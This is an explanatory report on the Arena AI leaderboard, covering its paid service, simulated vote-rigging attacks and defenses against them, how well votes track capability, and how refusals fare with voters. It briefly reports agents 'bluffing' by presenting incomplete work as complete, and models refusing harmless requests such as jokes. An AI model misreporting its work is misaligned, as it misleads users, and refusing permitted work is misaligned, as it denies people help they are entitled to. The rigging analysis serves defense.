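The hardest problem is that the proofs assume all the models arrive together, while on Arena they arrive one by one. A developer could enter a copy, see a disappointing score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until one scored well by chance. Preventing this would require some limit on when developers can add models or revise their rankings. Arena doesn't currently ask developers to rank their models.

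### Who pays Arena?

In September 2025, Arena launched a paid evaluation service for the labs it ranks and for other businesses. Customers get detailed analysis of how people judge their models, samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times, according to LMArena's *AI Evaluations*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times the rate in December. Customers pay for what they use instead of subscribing, so this income could fall quickly if a few large labs ran fewer tests.

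In March 2026, TechCrunch asked Arena's founders whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest. It is, although that doesn't mean Arena has favored its customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared months before Arena's paid service, so payments for that service can't explain the unequal treatment the paper reports.

Arena has promised to evaluate all models by the same method regardless of its commercial interests, to keep a sizable share of battles for public and open-source models, and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models. It also publishes its ranking code and some of its votes. Outsiders can use these to check the calculation, but they can't see how Arena treats paying customers in private tests, because it doesn't publish those results. An independent auditor with access to all the votes and private scores would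 be a much stronger safeguard than a promise of neutrality.

Arena also has a commercial reason to stay honest. First place would be worth little to the labs if readers thought it was for sale, so secretly raising a customer's rating would be a foolish risk. A more likely problem is that the service works as advertised and favors labs that can afford more testing. These labs learn what Arena's voters like and use this to improve their models, and the others fall behind on the leaderboard.

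Chen, Zhang and Hardt study this kind of competition in *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026). Hays and colleagues describe the paper's model as a game between a benchmark's maker and several developers, who may respond with improvements that help only on that benchmark.

Developers might do this even if none of them wants to. For example, two developers might have equally good models, and each could gain 30 points by spending money on tuning that pleases Arena's voters but doesn't help anyone else. If only one tunes its model, it leads by 30 points, but if both do, they are level again and have wasted the money. Each is still better off tuning, whether or not the other does, if 30 points are worth more to it than the tuning costs. Style control weakens this incentive, but only for length and formatting.

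## How easily can votes be rigged, and what prevents it?

Tuning a model to please Arena's voters works only if people really prefer its answers, whereas people who rig votes try to move a model's rank regardless of which answers they prefer. Insincere votes count the same as sincere ones in the Bradley-Terry fit, so the damage depends mostly on how many votes someone can cast before getting caught.

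### Why a few votes are enough

Adding a win raises a model's rating by about as much as removing one lowers it, which is 347/n points for a model with n votes and evenly matched opponents. Rigging is therefore cheap for a model with few votes, however many the whole leaderboard has:

| Model | Its votes | Extra wins needed to gain 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the French ranking, December 2025 | 179 | 5 |
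| Gemini 4 Carbon, mid-November 2026 | 4,273 | 123 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, mid-November 2026 | 20,779 | 599 |
| An older Google model | 132,181 | 3,809 |

On November 22, 2026, ten extra points would have lifted the model in tenth place on the text leaderboard to fifth.

Votes between two other models can also change a third model's rank, because the fit estimates all the strengths together. Suppose A has a rating of 1,000, B has 1,005 and C has 900, and each pair has 1,000 votes. If someone adds votes for C over B, B's rating falls, and A passes B after about 33 such votes. Adding votes for A over B would take about 21. The indirect votes also help A only against B, whereas A's own wins help it against every model. But a person who votes on randomly drawn pairs will have more chances to cast indirect votes, because A's rivals appear far more often than A.

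### What the simulations found

Most kinds of rigging require knowing which models are in a battle. Although the models are anonymous, people can often identify them on both text and image leaderboards, as Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) report in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), including members of Arena's team, estimated how many votes an attacker would need to rig a ranking. They started from 1.67 million real votes on 129 models and simulated an attacker who recognizes the target model 95% of the time. The attacker always votes for or against the target when they recognize it, and otherwise abstains. The simulation showed all models about equally often and had no defenses.

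| Move | Votes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Six of the eight one-place moves tested within the top five took fewer than 1,000 votes. But pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125, because it already had 77,509 votes.

The prompts are the larger obstacle. Only about 1.6% of battles included any given model, so the attacker had to sit through more than 60 battles for each useful one. At one prompt every ten seconds, 206,000 prompts would take 24 days without a break. (The vote counts match the share of battles that really included the target, so they seem to leave out votes that the attacker cast by mistake.)

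Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) removed much of this waste in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* by simulating an attacker who votes in every battle, choosing whichever result helps the target most. With 20,000 new votes added to about 1.7 million real ones, rigging only the target's battles raised a mid-ranked model by about four places on average, while rigging every battle raised it by about ten. With 50,000 new votes, rigging every battle raised it by about 22 places. The target rose five or six places even when it never appeared in the new battles, which confirms that votes between other models affect its rank.

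This approach needs fewer prompts but many more votes, which gives a site far more to detect. Only about 310 of the 20,000 battles would have included the target, so the attacker cast about 65 times as many insincere votes as voting only in those battles would have required, for two and a half times the gain.

The ten-place figure is also for an attacker who always knows which models are answering. In a more realistic test, with 25 models and imperfect recognition, the average gain was three to five places. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other people at the same time reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place. Adjusting for length didn't prevent the rigging either.

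Three kinds of manipulation appear in *Leaderboard Hacking*, which Fleisig and colleagues published in November 2026. They used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models:

| What the attacker adds | Limit | Largest gain | How common were large gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere votes | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 models rose more than ten places |
| Prompts that suit the target | 10,000 votes | 15 places | some ranks moved after 500 prompts |
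| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places | most gains were one to seven places |
| Copies, then prompts | both limits | 45 places | nine models rose more than ten places |

Small gains took far fewer insincere votes. Fewer than 2,000 were enough to raise a model two or three places. Models were easiest to raise when many others were less than 50 points above them, as is the case for much of Arena's current top 30.

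Skewing the prompts is the hardest of these methods to call cheating, because the attacker can vote sincerely and doesn't need to know which models are answering. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when all the added prompts were in Hungarian, a language in which it did unusually well.

As in the earlier three-model example, adding copies helps the target by giving it more opponents that it beats more easily than its rivals do. Each copy in the simulation also came with its own battles. An average model in this dataset has about 3,600 battles, so ten copies would add about 36,000, more than a third of the original data. In practice, someone would have to persuade Arena to list all ten and then wait for people to vote on them. The 45-place gain would require this too, and it was exceptional even in the simulation.

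Rankings can also shift without an attacker. When the researchers removed one developer's family of models from the data, other models moved by one to four places relative to each other. Removing Claude models had the largest effect, probably because one of them had far more battles than any other model. Removing the same number of battles at random caused only some of this movement.

### Would it work on the live leaderboard?

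None of these studies tried to change Arena's real rankings, for ethical reasons. They added votes to saved data, where no filter removed them. *Leaderboard Hacking* also let the attacker control up to 10% of the votes, and its dataset is small compared with Arena's live text leaderboard, which had over five million votes by the paper's count and 9.2 million on November 22.

The paper tested manipulation after shrinking the dataset to a quarter of its size and after doubling it. Manipulating the same percentage of votes gave roughly the same gain each time, so the number of votes needed grows about linearly with the size of the dataset. Ten percent of today's text leaderboard would be more than 900,000 votes, too many for anyone to add unnoticed.

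However, this comparison makes the ranks of new models look harder to rig than they are. A model added last week has only a few thousand votes, even if the whole leaderboard has millions, and Arena shows new models more often. If a model appeared in 10% of battles, the 696 votes in the first simulation would take about 7,000 prompts instead of 45,000. The ranks of new models near the top also get the most attention. Smaller leaderboards are easier to rig too, and *Leaderboard Hacking* predicts that its results will carry over to those with around 100,000 votes.

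There is no well-documented case of successful rigging on Arena. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published their paper, Arena knew of no attempts. An anonymous forum user later claimed to have rigged Arena votes and profited by betting on the result. Arena replied that it had protections against this. The post was removed, and nobody appears to have confirmed either account.

The betting, at least, is real. Kalshi and Polymarket, two sites where people trade contracts on future events, run monthly markets on which model or company will lead Arena's text ranking without style control. On Polymarket alone, trading in this market reached $36.3 million in December 2025 and was $4.2 million in October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). (Trading volume counts every sale, so much less than this is at stake when the market closes.)

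Bettors in these markets could profit from even a brief change in rank. Kalshi will settle its December market using the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, and Polymarket will check the ranking two hours later. If Arena found and removed insincere votes in January, the ranking would recover, but the bets would probably stand.

How tempting it is to rig votes to win a bet depends on how close the race is. On November 24, Polymarket's prices implied a 1.45% chance that Anthropic would lead at the end of the month. A $1,000 bet at that price would have paid about $69,000, if enough people had taken the other side. But an Anthropic model would have had to pass three Google models to take first place. Kalshi's contracts name a single model, so a bet there could be won by moving Google's second-place model past its first, which was only 11 points ahead. Less money was available on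 Kalshi, though, with about $97,000 traded in October.

Developers have less reason to rig votes, because getting caught would hurt them much more than losing a rank. They can also use private testing to pick a version that voters like better, which breaks no rules and can gain more points than a few hundred insincere votes.

### What each defense costs

Huang, Nasr and colleagues express the cost of an attack with N actions, each of them a prompt or a vote, as

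cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

Here m is the number of actions the site allows per account, c_account is the price of an account, c_action is the price of each action, and c_detector is the one-time cost of learning to recognize the models. The brackets mean rounding up. Without defenses, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total is roughly c_detector, which the researchers put at no more than $440. But Arena already had bot detection, rate limits and filters when they began, and they worked with Arena on further defenses, including login and tests to tell people from bots.

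Requiring login raises the cost of each account (c_account), and rate limits lower the number of actions each account can take (m). They work best together, because an attacker could get around a limit of 100 actions by starting again if no account were needed, or keep voting from a single account if there were no limit. With both, an attacker would need 450 accounts to submit the 45,000 prompts needed to move a model from second place to first. However, requiring login may lead some honest visitors to leave or ask different questions, which would change the prompt mix.

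Rejecting repeated prompts could raise the cost of an attack much more. By the paper's estimate, preparing for each new prompt costs about $2.20, so 45,000 would cost $99,000. That may overstate the protection, because the attack Min and colleagues simulated still worked on prompts the attacker hadn't prepared for.

Sites can also look for unusual voting patterns. An attacker who votes only when a particular model appears will skip more than 98% of battles if all models appear equally often, so limiting skips would help. Voters who always press the same button are also easy to catch. In one test, Min and colleagues suspended voters after 100 identical choices in a row, which removed about 80% of the gain from this simple form of rigging.

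Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a more general test, which calculates how likely a person's votes would be if they shared the crowd's preferences and flags anyone whose votes are improbable at the 1% level. It caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. To catch the second group, Arena could publish slightly wrong ratings and check whose votes match them. This worked better with larger errors, but the errors would also mislead the leaderboard's readers.

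Even a well-calibrated test at the 1% level would wrongly flag about 4,800 of the 477,322 voters in that dataset if all of them were honest. Voters cast an average of only 3.5 votes each, too few to learn much about any one person. An attacker with enough money could hire many people to vote a few times each, and the researchers concede that stopping this would be almost impossible.

Suspicious voting patterns can have innocent causes, as a leaderboard for Arabic synthetic voices shows. One voice won 91 of 92 battles in a sudden surge of votes, and a proposed filter would have dropped it from second place to 15th. According to a summary of Rashad's *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard*, reviewers concluded that the votes were legitimate because the voice was especially good at Saudi and Gulf Arabic. Deleting the votes would have been unfair to the developer, but counting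 them all equally may overstate how much speakers of other dialects would like the voice.

Min and colleagues also tried discarding surprising votes, whoever cast them. When they ignored wins by models given less than a 30% chance of winning, rigging all battles still raised the target model six or seven places. The filter would also distort ratings based on honest votes, because a model at least 147 points ahead of another would win every counted vote between them, and the gap would keep growing without justification.

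Skewed prompts need a different defense, since the votes may be sincere. *Leaderboard Hacking* suggests grouping prompts by language or topic and giving each group equal weight. This limits what someone can gain by flooding one group, but it gives each vote in a small group more influence. With 40 languages and 100,000 votes, a language with 200 votes would count for 2.5% of the rating instead of 0.2%, so a few insincere votes there would do more harm. Weighting each group by its past share of votes would avoid this. Any grouping can still miss the category an attacker chooses. When the researchers grouped prompts by features such as creativity and math instead of language, skewed prompts could still raise a model by up to 14 places.

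TTS Arena, a leaderboard for synthetic voices, goes further and doesn't count votes on prompts that users type themselves. It also requires people to sign in, silently excludes risky votes, searches for groups of accounts that favor one model, and recalculates the ratings after removing suspicious votes. Arena could adopt most of these measures, but excluding votes on users' own prompts would lose the variety that makes its data useful.

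To limit the effect of added copies, *Leaderboard Hacking* changes the rating calculation itself. It ranks models by how many others they beat head to head, then gives each win by the model in place r a weight of

w = (1 − b) + b/r

where b sets the strength of the adjustment. At b = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Higher values reduce the influence of wins by weak models. For each setting, the researchers found the most that added copies could raise each model:

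| b | Average gain in places | Largest gain in places | Agreement with the ordinary ranking (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 |

The researchers prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to eight but slightly raises the average gain. A setting of 0.5 looks like the better compromise, because it lowers both and reorders about 19 pairs of models instead of 40. The researchers tested the weighting only against added copies, not against insincere votes or skewed prompts.

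The weighting also has a drawback that the table doesn't include. With b at 0.75, a win by the top model counts fully and a win by the second counts for 0.625. If the two split their battles evenly, the top model gets 62% of the weighted wins, which puts it 82 points ahead. Ratings calculated this way no longer predict win rates, so they shouldn't replace Arena's. Arena could still use them as a check, looking more closely at any model whose rank drops sharply under the weighting.

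## How well do the rankings track capability?

Even a sincere vote records only which of two answers a person preferred, on a prompt they chose, usually after a single exchange. On the French site compar:IA, 89% of the votes analyzed in *What Wins a Vote?* came after one prompt. Capability means what a model can do when the task is hard and someone checks the result. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web, likewise doesn't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Votes could still be a good guide to capability if the models people like best also do best on tests.

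### Correlations with benchmarks

*What Wins a Vote?* compares compar:IA's ranking with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests. The last two columns give the rank correlations:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | many benchmarks combined | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
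| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | visual puzzles | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| LiveBench | mixed, regularly updated questions | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Aider Polyglot | coding in several languages | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The votes track capability to some degree. The lower figures are very uncertain because they cover so few models. With 17 models, the true correlation with LiveBench could be from about −0.1 to 0.75. These are also French votes, and Arena's might track capability better or worse. The raw rankings from compar:IA and Arena have a correlation of 0.79 across 49 models, so compar:IA's voters agree with Arena's only slightly more than with the capability index.

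Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered all seven correlations. But every interval for the difference includes zero, and many models appear in several rows, so the seven drops are weaker evidence than they look. The comparison with the Epoch index also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that style control moves most.

A correlation of 0.72 sounds reassuring, but it mostly reflects the easy part of the task, which is telling strong models from weak ones. Among models of similar strength, the correlation is much lower. If r is the correlation across all models, and u is the spread of ratings in a smaller group divided by the spread in the full set, the correlation within the group is roughly

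r′ = r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

The top 15 models on Arena's text leaderboard have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the full set has a standard deviation of 100, then u is 0.1, and a correlation of 0.72 falls to 0.10. For two models drawn from the full set, the one with the higher rating would also have the higher benchmark score about 76% of the time. For two of the top 15, it would be about 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. (The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, so these are rough figures.)

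### The leading models, one by one

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table compares its scores from September 2026, from Artificial Analysis and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), with Arena's text leaderboard of November 22:

| Model | Arena rank | Arena rating | Intelligence Index |
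|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 1,504 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 1,502 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 1,498 | 41 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 12 | 1,498 | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not in top 15 | – | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not in top 15 | – | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not in top 15 | – | 47 |

GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, yet no OpenAI model was in Arena's top 15. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 12 points behind Astra on the index but ahead of it on Arena. Models' reasoning settings sometimes differ between the two rankings, which could explain a point or two but probably not a 12-point gap.

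Epoch AI's *Models* shows a similar contrast, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic holding the ten highest scores on the Epoch index. The newest of those models came out on September 3, so the list may not include Gemini 4 yet.

Arena and Artificial Analysis agreed on first place this autumn. Gemini 4 Carbon led a newer version of the Intelligence Index with 59 points in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and led Arena's text leaderboard in November. But on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of how well agents do office work, the order was nearly the reverse of Arena's: Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1,678, Muse Wonder 1,659, Carbon 1,609 and Argon 1,483. On Arena's text leaderboard, Carbon was first, Argon second, Muse Wonder fourth and Kimi K3.1 Pro 29th, according to IT之家.

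A capability index also has limits, because its ranking depends on which tests it includes and how it weights them. Still, someone who needs an agent for office work would learn more from AA-Briefcase than from votes on chat responses.

### When a newer model ranks below an older one

Arena added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.8 in June. In mid-November, IT之家 listed Opus 4.6 sixth with 1,503 points and Opus 4.8 27th with 1,482. Voters would therefore choose the older model in about 53% of battles between the two.

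Chance probably doesn't explain the 21-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 had 84,375 votes and a margin of error of 3 points. If Opus 4.8's was 4 points, like that of Fable 5, which joined Arena the same week, the margin of error on the gap was 5 points.

The newer model was clearly better on tested tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in February, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In early June, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a third-party copy of the scores, listed Opus 4.7 at 57.3 and Opus 4.8 at 61.4. The copy doesn't give the index version, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 on both dates, so the scores are probably comparable. Opus 4.8 was also the most factual Opus model up to that point in Arena's own fact-checks.

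The likeliest explanation is that Anthropic improved the model mostly at work that chat prompts rarely call for, such as long coding tasks, and that voters slightly preferred the older model's way of answering. The Fable models show a milder version of the same pattern. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have almost the same text rating as Fable 5. But on Arena's leaderboard for building websites, Fable 5.2 was 96 points ahead of Fable 5.1 in mid-November, enough to win 63% of battles. (It ran at a slightly different reasoning setting.)

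Other companies' models show such reversals too. On Arena's text leaderboard, a version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 ranks 101st, above three reasoning models, GPT-5.2 (108th), GPT-5 (113th) and o3 (119th). On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash was fifth and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was 15th, although Pro scored 155 on the Epoch index and Flash 140.

If both models can write a good birthday toast, it is reasonable for voters to pick the one with the nicer style. But it would be a mistake to take the resulting ranking as evidence that Opus 4.6 is the more capable model.

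### Can voters tell which answer is correct?

Early evidence was encouraging. Chiang and colleagues (2024) had experts fact-check and judge a sample of Arena battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. Crowd votes matched the experts' choices 72% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because one model in each pair was much stronger. Suppose the crowd picks GPT-4 Turbo in 75% of battles and the experts pick it in 80%. Even if their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's κ corrects for this:

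κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 78% observed agreement, κ would be 0.13/0.35, or 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experiment also provides little evidence about today's leading models, because their mistakes are harder to spot than those of a weak model from 2023.

Some voters don't take the time to read the answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) collected votes online and at a research conference, and counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. This check and a related filter removed 394 of 1,685 votes (23%) in the first stage and 9% in a later stage. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in the first stage, but those checks only required them to notice that one answer was off-topic, which is far easier than noticing a wrong date in a fluent paragraph.

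In July 2026, Arena (2026) addressed the problem directly by adding an optional ranking that includes factual accuracy. Arena took about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles and extracted more than 2 million claims that could be looked up online. AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the text battles, 87% of claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false one. (Errors probably cluster, so the real share should be lower.)

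For each battle, Arena compares t_A and t_B, the average probabilities that the two answers' claims are true, and turns the difference into a score between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/T))

T is a constant that makes these scores vary about as much as the votes do. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. Arena then fits the ratings to both the votes and the factual scores, giving the factual scores a weight of 25%.

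Across models, preference and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factual accuracy rose. OpenAI's and xAI's models gained points or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's lost points or held steady. This may partly explain why OpenAI does better on capability indexes than on Arena's text leaderboard.

Voters may notice errors and still choose an answer that is more useful in other ways, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that they can't spot errors. A more direct test would count how often people choose the more accurate of two otherwise similar answers, but Arena's post doesn't report this. *DR-Arena* (2026), a study of AI research agents, suggests that voters do miss errors. Its automated examiner preferred a Perplexity model to a Claude Opus model that people had ranked higher. *DR-Arena*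 attributes the difference to the examiner's penalty for invented details and people's taste for fluency. That explanation is based on reading battle logs, and the examiner is an AI system that could have biases of its own.

Fact-checking covers only one kind of correctness. It can catch a false claim about a law, but not a bad argument built from true claims or a program that fails on unusual input.

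### Do expert prompts and expert voters help?

Since November 2025, Arena has had a separate leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up about 5.5% of the total. It identifies them by how specific they are and how much reasoning they need. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared these ratings with those for general prompts, using data from December 1, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 1,460 on general prompts and Grok 4.1 was rated 1,465, but Opus was 105 points ahead on expert prompts, enough to win 65% of battles. Models that reason before answering were typically rated 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while other models were typically rated 9 points lower.

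This may be because people who ask hard questions are better at recognizing good answers, or because hard questions expose bigger differences between models. Either way, the expert ranking is probably the better guide to capability. It also partly corrects the reversal among OpenAI's models, since GPT-5 models gained at least 14 points on expert prompts and ChatGPT-4o lost 18.

The results for individual models are noisier, though. Opus 4.5 gained more with extended reasoning turned off (85 points) than with it on (52), which would be surprising if expert voters mainly rewarded correct answers. But Arena had listed the model only five days earlier. If each version had 5,000 votes by then, about 275 would have come from expert prompts. Each rating would then have a margin of error of 41 points, so the 33-point difference could easily be due to chance.

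A hard prompt does not guarantee an expert voter. A patient can paste in a detailed medical report and not know which interpretation is right. *SciArena* (2025) addresses this problem by recruiting researchers to vote on answers to questions about the scientific literature. It collected 20,832 votes and checked their quality on 400 examples, 100 from each field, using accuracy and weighted Cohen's κ. *SciArena* concluded that the votes were reliable.

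Specialists should catch more errors than a general crowd, but they can still agree on a wrong answer. Two biologists can both like a summary that misreports a paper neither has read. To test how often voters miss errors, a site could add subtle ones to some answers and count how often voters still choose those answers. *RSI Arena*'s attention checks are similar, but they use off-topic answers instead of plausible mistakes.

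### Agents and code

Correctness matters more when a model builds software or carries out a long task, because a polished description doesn't help if the result doesn't work. On Arena's code leaderboards, people still vote between two results, but they can try both websites first. A broken button is much easier to notice than a false claim in an essay. The ratings are also further apart, with 134 points between first and tenth place in web development in mid-November, compared with 29 on the text leaderboard.

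That makes these votes better evidence of capability, at least for problems a user would notice. A site can look fine and still leak its customers' passwords. Hidden tests and a security review would catch faults that users would miss in a few minutes of clicking.

For agents, Arena has replaced head-to-head votes altogether. Its leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses sessions in which a person works with one randomly chosen model that can search the web, write files and run commands. Arena counted 160,480 such tasks in one week. Because it assigns models at random, no model gets more than its share of hard tasks except by chance. The effect of a model on any signal is therefore

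effect = average outcome with that model − average outcome across all models

Recent sessions get more weight, which reduces the problem of old votes described earlier. Since November 18, the headline score has been the average of four signals, according to Arena (2026):

| Signal | What Arena measures | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | whether the user confirms that the task is done | the user's click |
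| Praise vs. complaint | whether positive messages outnumber negative ones | the user's messages |
| Steerability | whether the model's responses satisfy the user, especially after corrections | the user's next message |
| Bash reliability | how often the model's commands fail through its own mistakes | the computer's output, judged by an AI model |

Three of the four signals still depend on what the user thinks of the work. The fourth is closer to a test, but a command that runs without errors can still calculate the wrong number. In mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 30.5%, and its praise score was 74%. If the five signals in use at the time counted equally, praise supplied about half of its total.

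The definitions of these signals matter, and Arena has already had to fix two of them. Steerability originally measured only how well a model responded to corrections, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. The command-line signal ignored sessions without errors, and so gave no credit for flawless work. When Arena changed that in October, many models moved in the rankings. Arena may also switch a session to a different model if a response is likely to fail, which could hide some of the first model's failures, depending on how Arena counts those sessions.

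The agent ranking gives different information from the text ranking. In late November, Fable 5.2 was first for agents and eighth for text, while Gemini 4 Argon was 11th for agents and second for text (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*). People who use an agent's work also have more to judge than people who only read two answers. But users will probably approve a financial analysis if they don't notice that one of its figures is wrong. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Determining whether such work is correct requires checks that don't rely on the user's opinion.

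Arena also uses an AI system, AutoEval, to estimate ratings for new models before enough votes arrive, but this doesn't solve the problem of judging correctness. In a separate study, Arena found that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

### What votes measure that tests miss

The strongest defense of Arena is that much of what people want from a chatbot has no correct answer. A fixed test can check a proof or a program, but it can't easily measure whether a condolence letter sounds sincere or an explanation suits a confused beginner. The question for Arena's text leaderboard is "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and users' preferences are a large part of the answer.

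Accuracy alone would also be a poor goal, because a model could avoid false claims by making no claims at all, which would make it useless. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) compares a helpful, detailed answer that is 90% true with a short one that is entirely true but says very little. Most people would want the first unless the stakes were very high.

Fresh prompts are another advantage of crowd voting. Developers can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, until its score is a poor guide to its performance on new problems. A model can't have memorized a question that nobody has asked yet. This protection is incomplete because some of Arena's prompts recur. Test makers can also get similar protection by keeping their questions secret. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses a private test set for AutomationBench-AA, which measures how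 well agents automate office workflows.

Scores on fixed tests are also hard to compare over time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in February 2026, 46 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 30 in September. Artificial Analysis had added harder tests to the index as models improved, and the model itself presumably hadn't become less capable. Comparing scores from different versions of the index therefore means little.

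## What do the rankings say about safety?

A safe model declines to help with serious harm, tells people when they are wrong, and doesn't take dangerous actions when it works alone. Arena voters tend to prefer factually correct answers, which rewards honesty to some degree, but they usually vote against refusals, even when the request was harmful. They can't see what a model would do with access to a company's network, because they see only two chat answers when they vote for the text leaderboard.

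### How do refusals fare in battles?

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied refusals in the widely used set of 57,477 Arena votes. Pasch kept the 49,938 battles with a single prompt and trained a classifier on hand-labeled examples to identify ethical refusals, technical refusals and disclaimers. The classifier was right 88% of the time. An ethical refusal declines because of safety, law or morality. A technical refusal declines because the model lacks something it needs, such as live data. A disclaimer mentions one of these concerns but attempts the task anyway.

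| Type of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Against a normal answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals only 4%.

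These figures allow a rough estimate of what caution costs on the leaderboard. After adjusting for the models involved and the length of their answers, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. With ties counted as half wins, that is a drop of about 35 points in the win rate. A model that refused one more prompt in every hundred would therefore lose about 2.4 rating points. Two or three more would cost it about as much as the gap between fifth and tenth place in November 2026. (The votes are from before 2025, so the penalty may have changed.)

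Voters had good reason to reject many of these refusals, however. OpenAI's moderation filter, which detects harmful text, didn't flag 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. Some of these prompts asked for lighthearted jokes or ways to cheat in video games, and a voter who dislikes being refused a joke isn't voting against safety. Refusals of flagged prompts did a little better, winning 11% of the time instead of 7%. When the filter flagged a request as illicit, refusals still lost more than twice as often as they won (34% to 15%), and the other 51% were ties, perhaps because both models often refused.

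*EvalTree* (2025) looked at Arena battles in which a filter flagged only one of the two answers as toxic. Voters chose the flagged answer 51% of the time and the other answer, which was often a refusal, 28% of the time. With ties split equally, the flagged answers had a win rate of 61%, equivalent to a lead of about 81 rating points in those battles. The filter also flags sexual and violent text, which may be harmless fiction, so this lead doesn't measure how much voters favor dangerous instructions.

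Vote counts alone can't show that refusing made a model lose, because models refuse unusual prompts and might have lost those battles anyway. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs to get around this problem. A model given nearly the same prompt many times will sometimes refuse and sometimes answer, partly by chance, so Kireyev compared what users did next in the two cases. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation. The other six showed no clear effect. This evidence comes from chat use, not Arena votes, but it suggests that refusals themselves put people off, at least with some models.

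AI judges are more forgiving of ethical refusals than people are. In the Arena battles that Pasch studied, ethical refusals had a win rate of 31% with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama 3 70B, compared with 8% among human voters. GPT-4o also rated ethical refusals above technical ones, while people did the reverse. A leaderboard that replaced its voters with AI judges would therefore penalize cautious models less. That wouldn't make it a better measure of safety, since developers train the judges to refuse too, and the judges may favor answers like their own.

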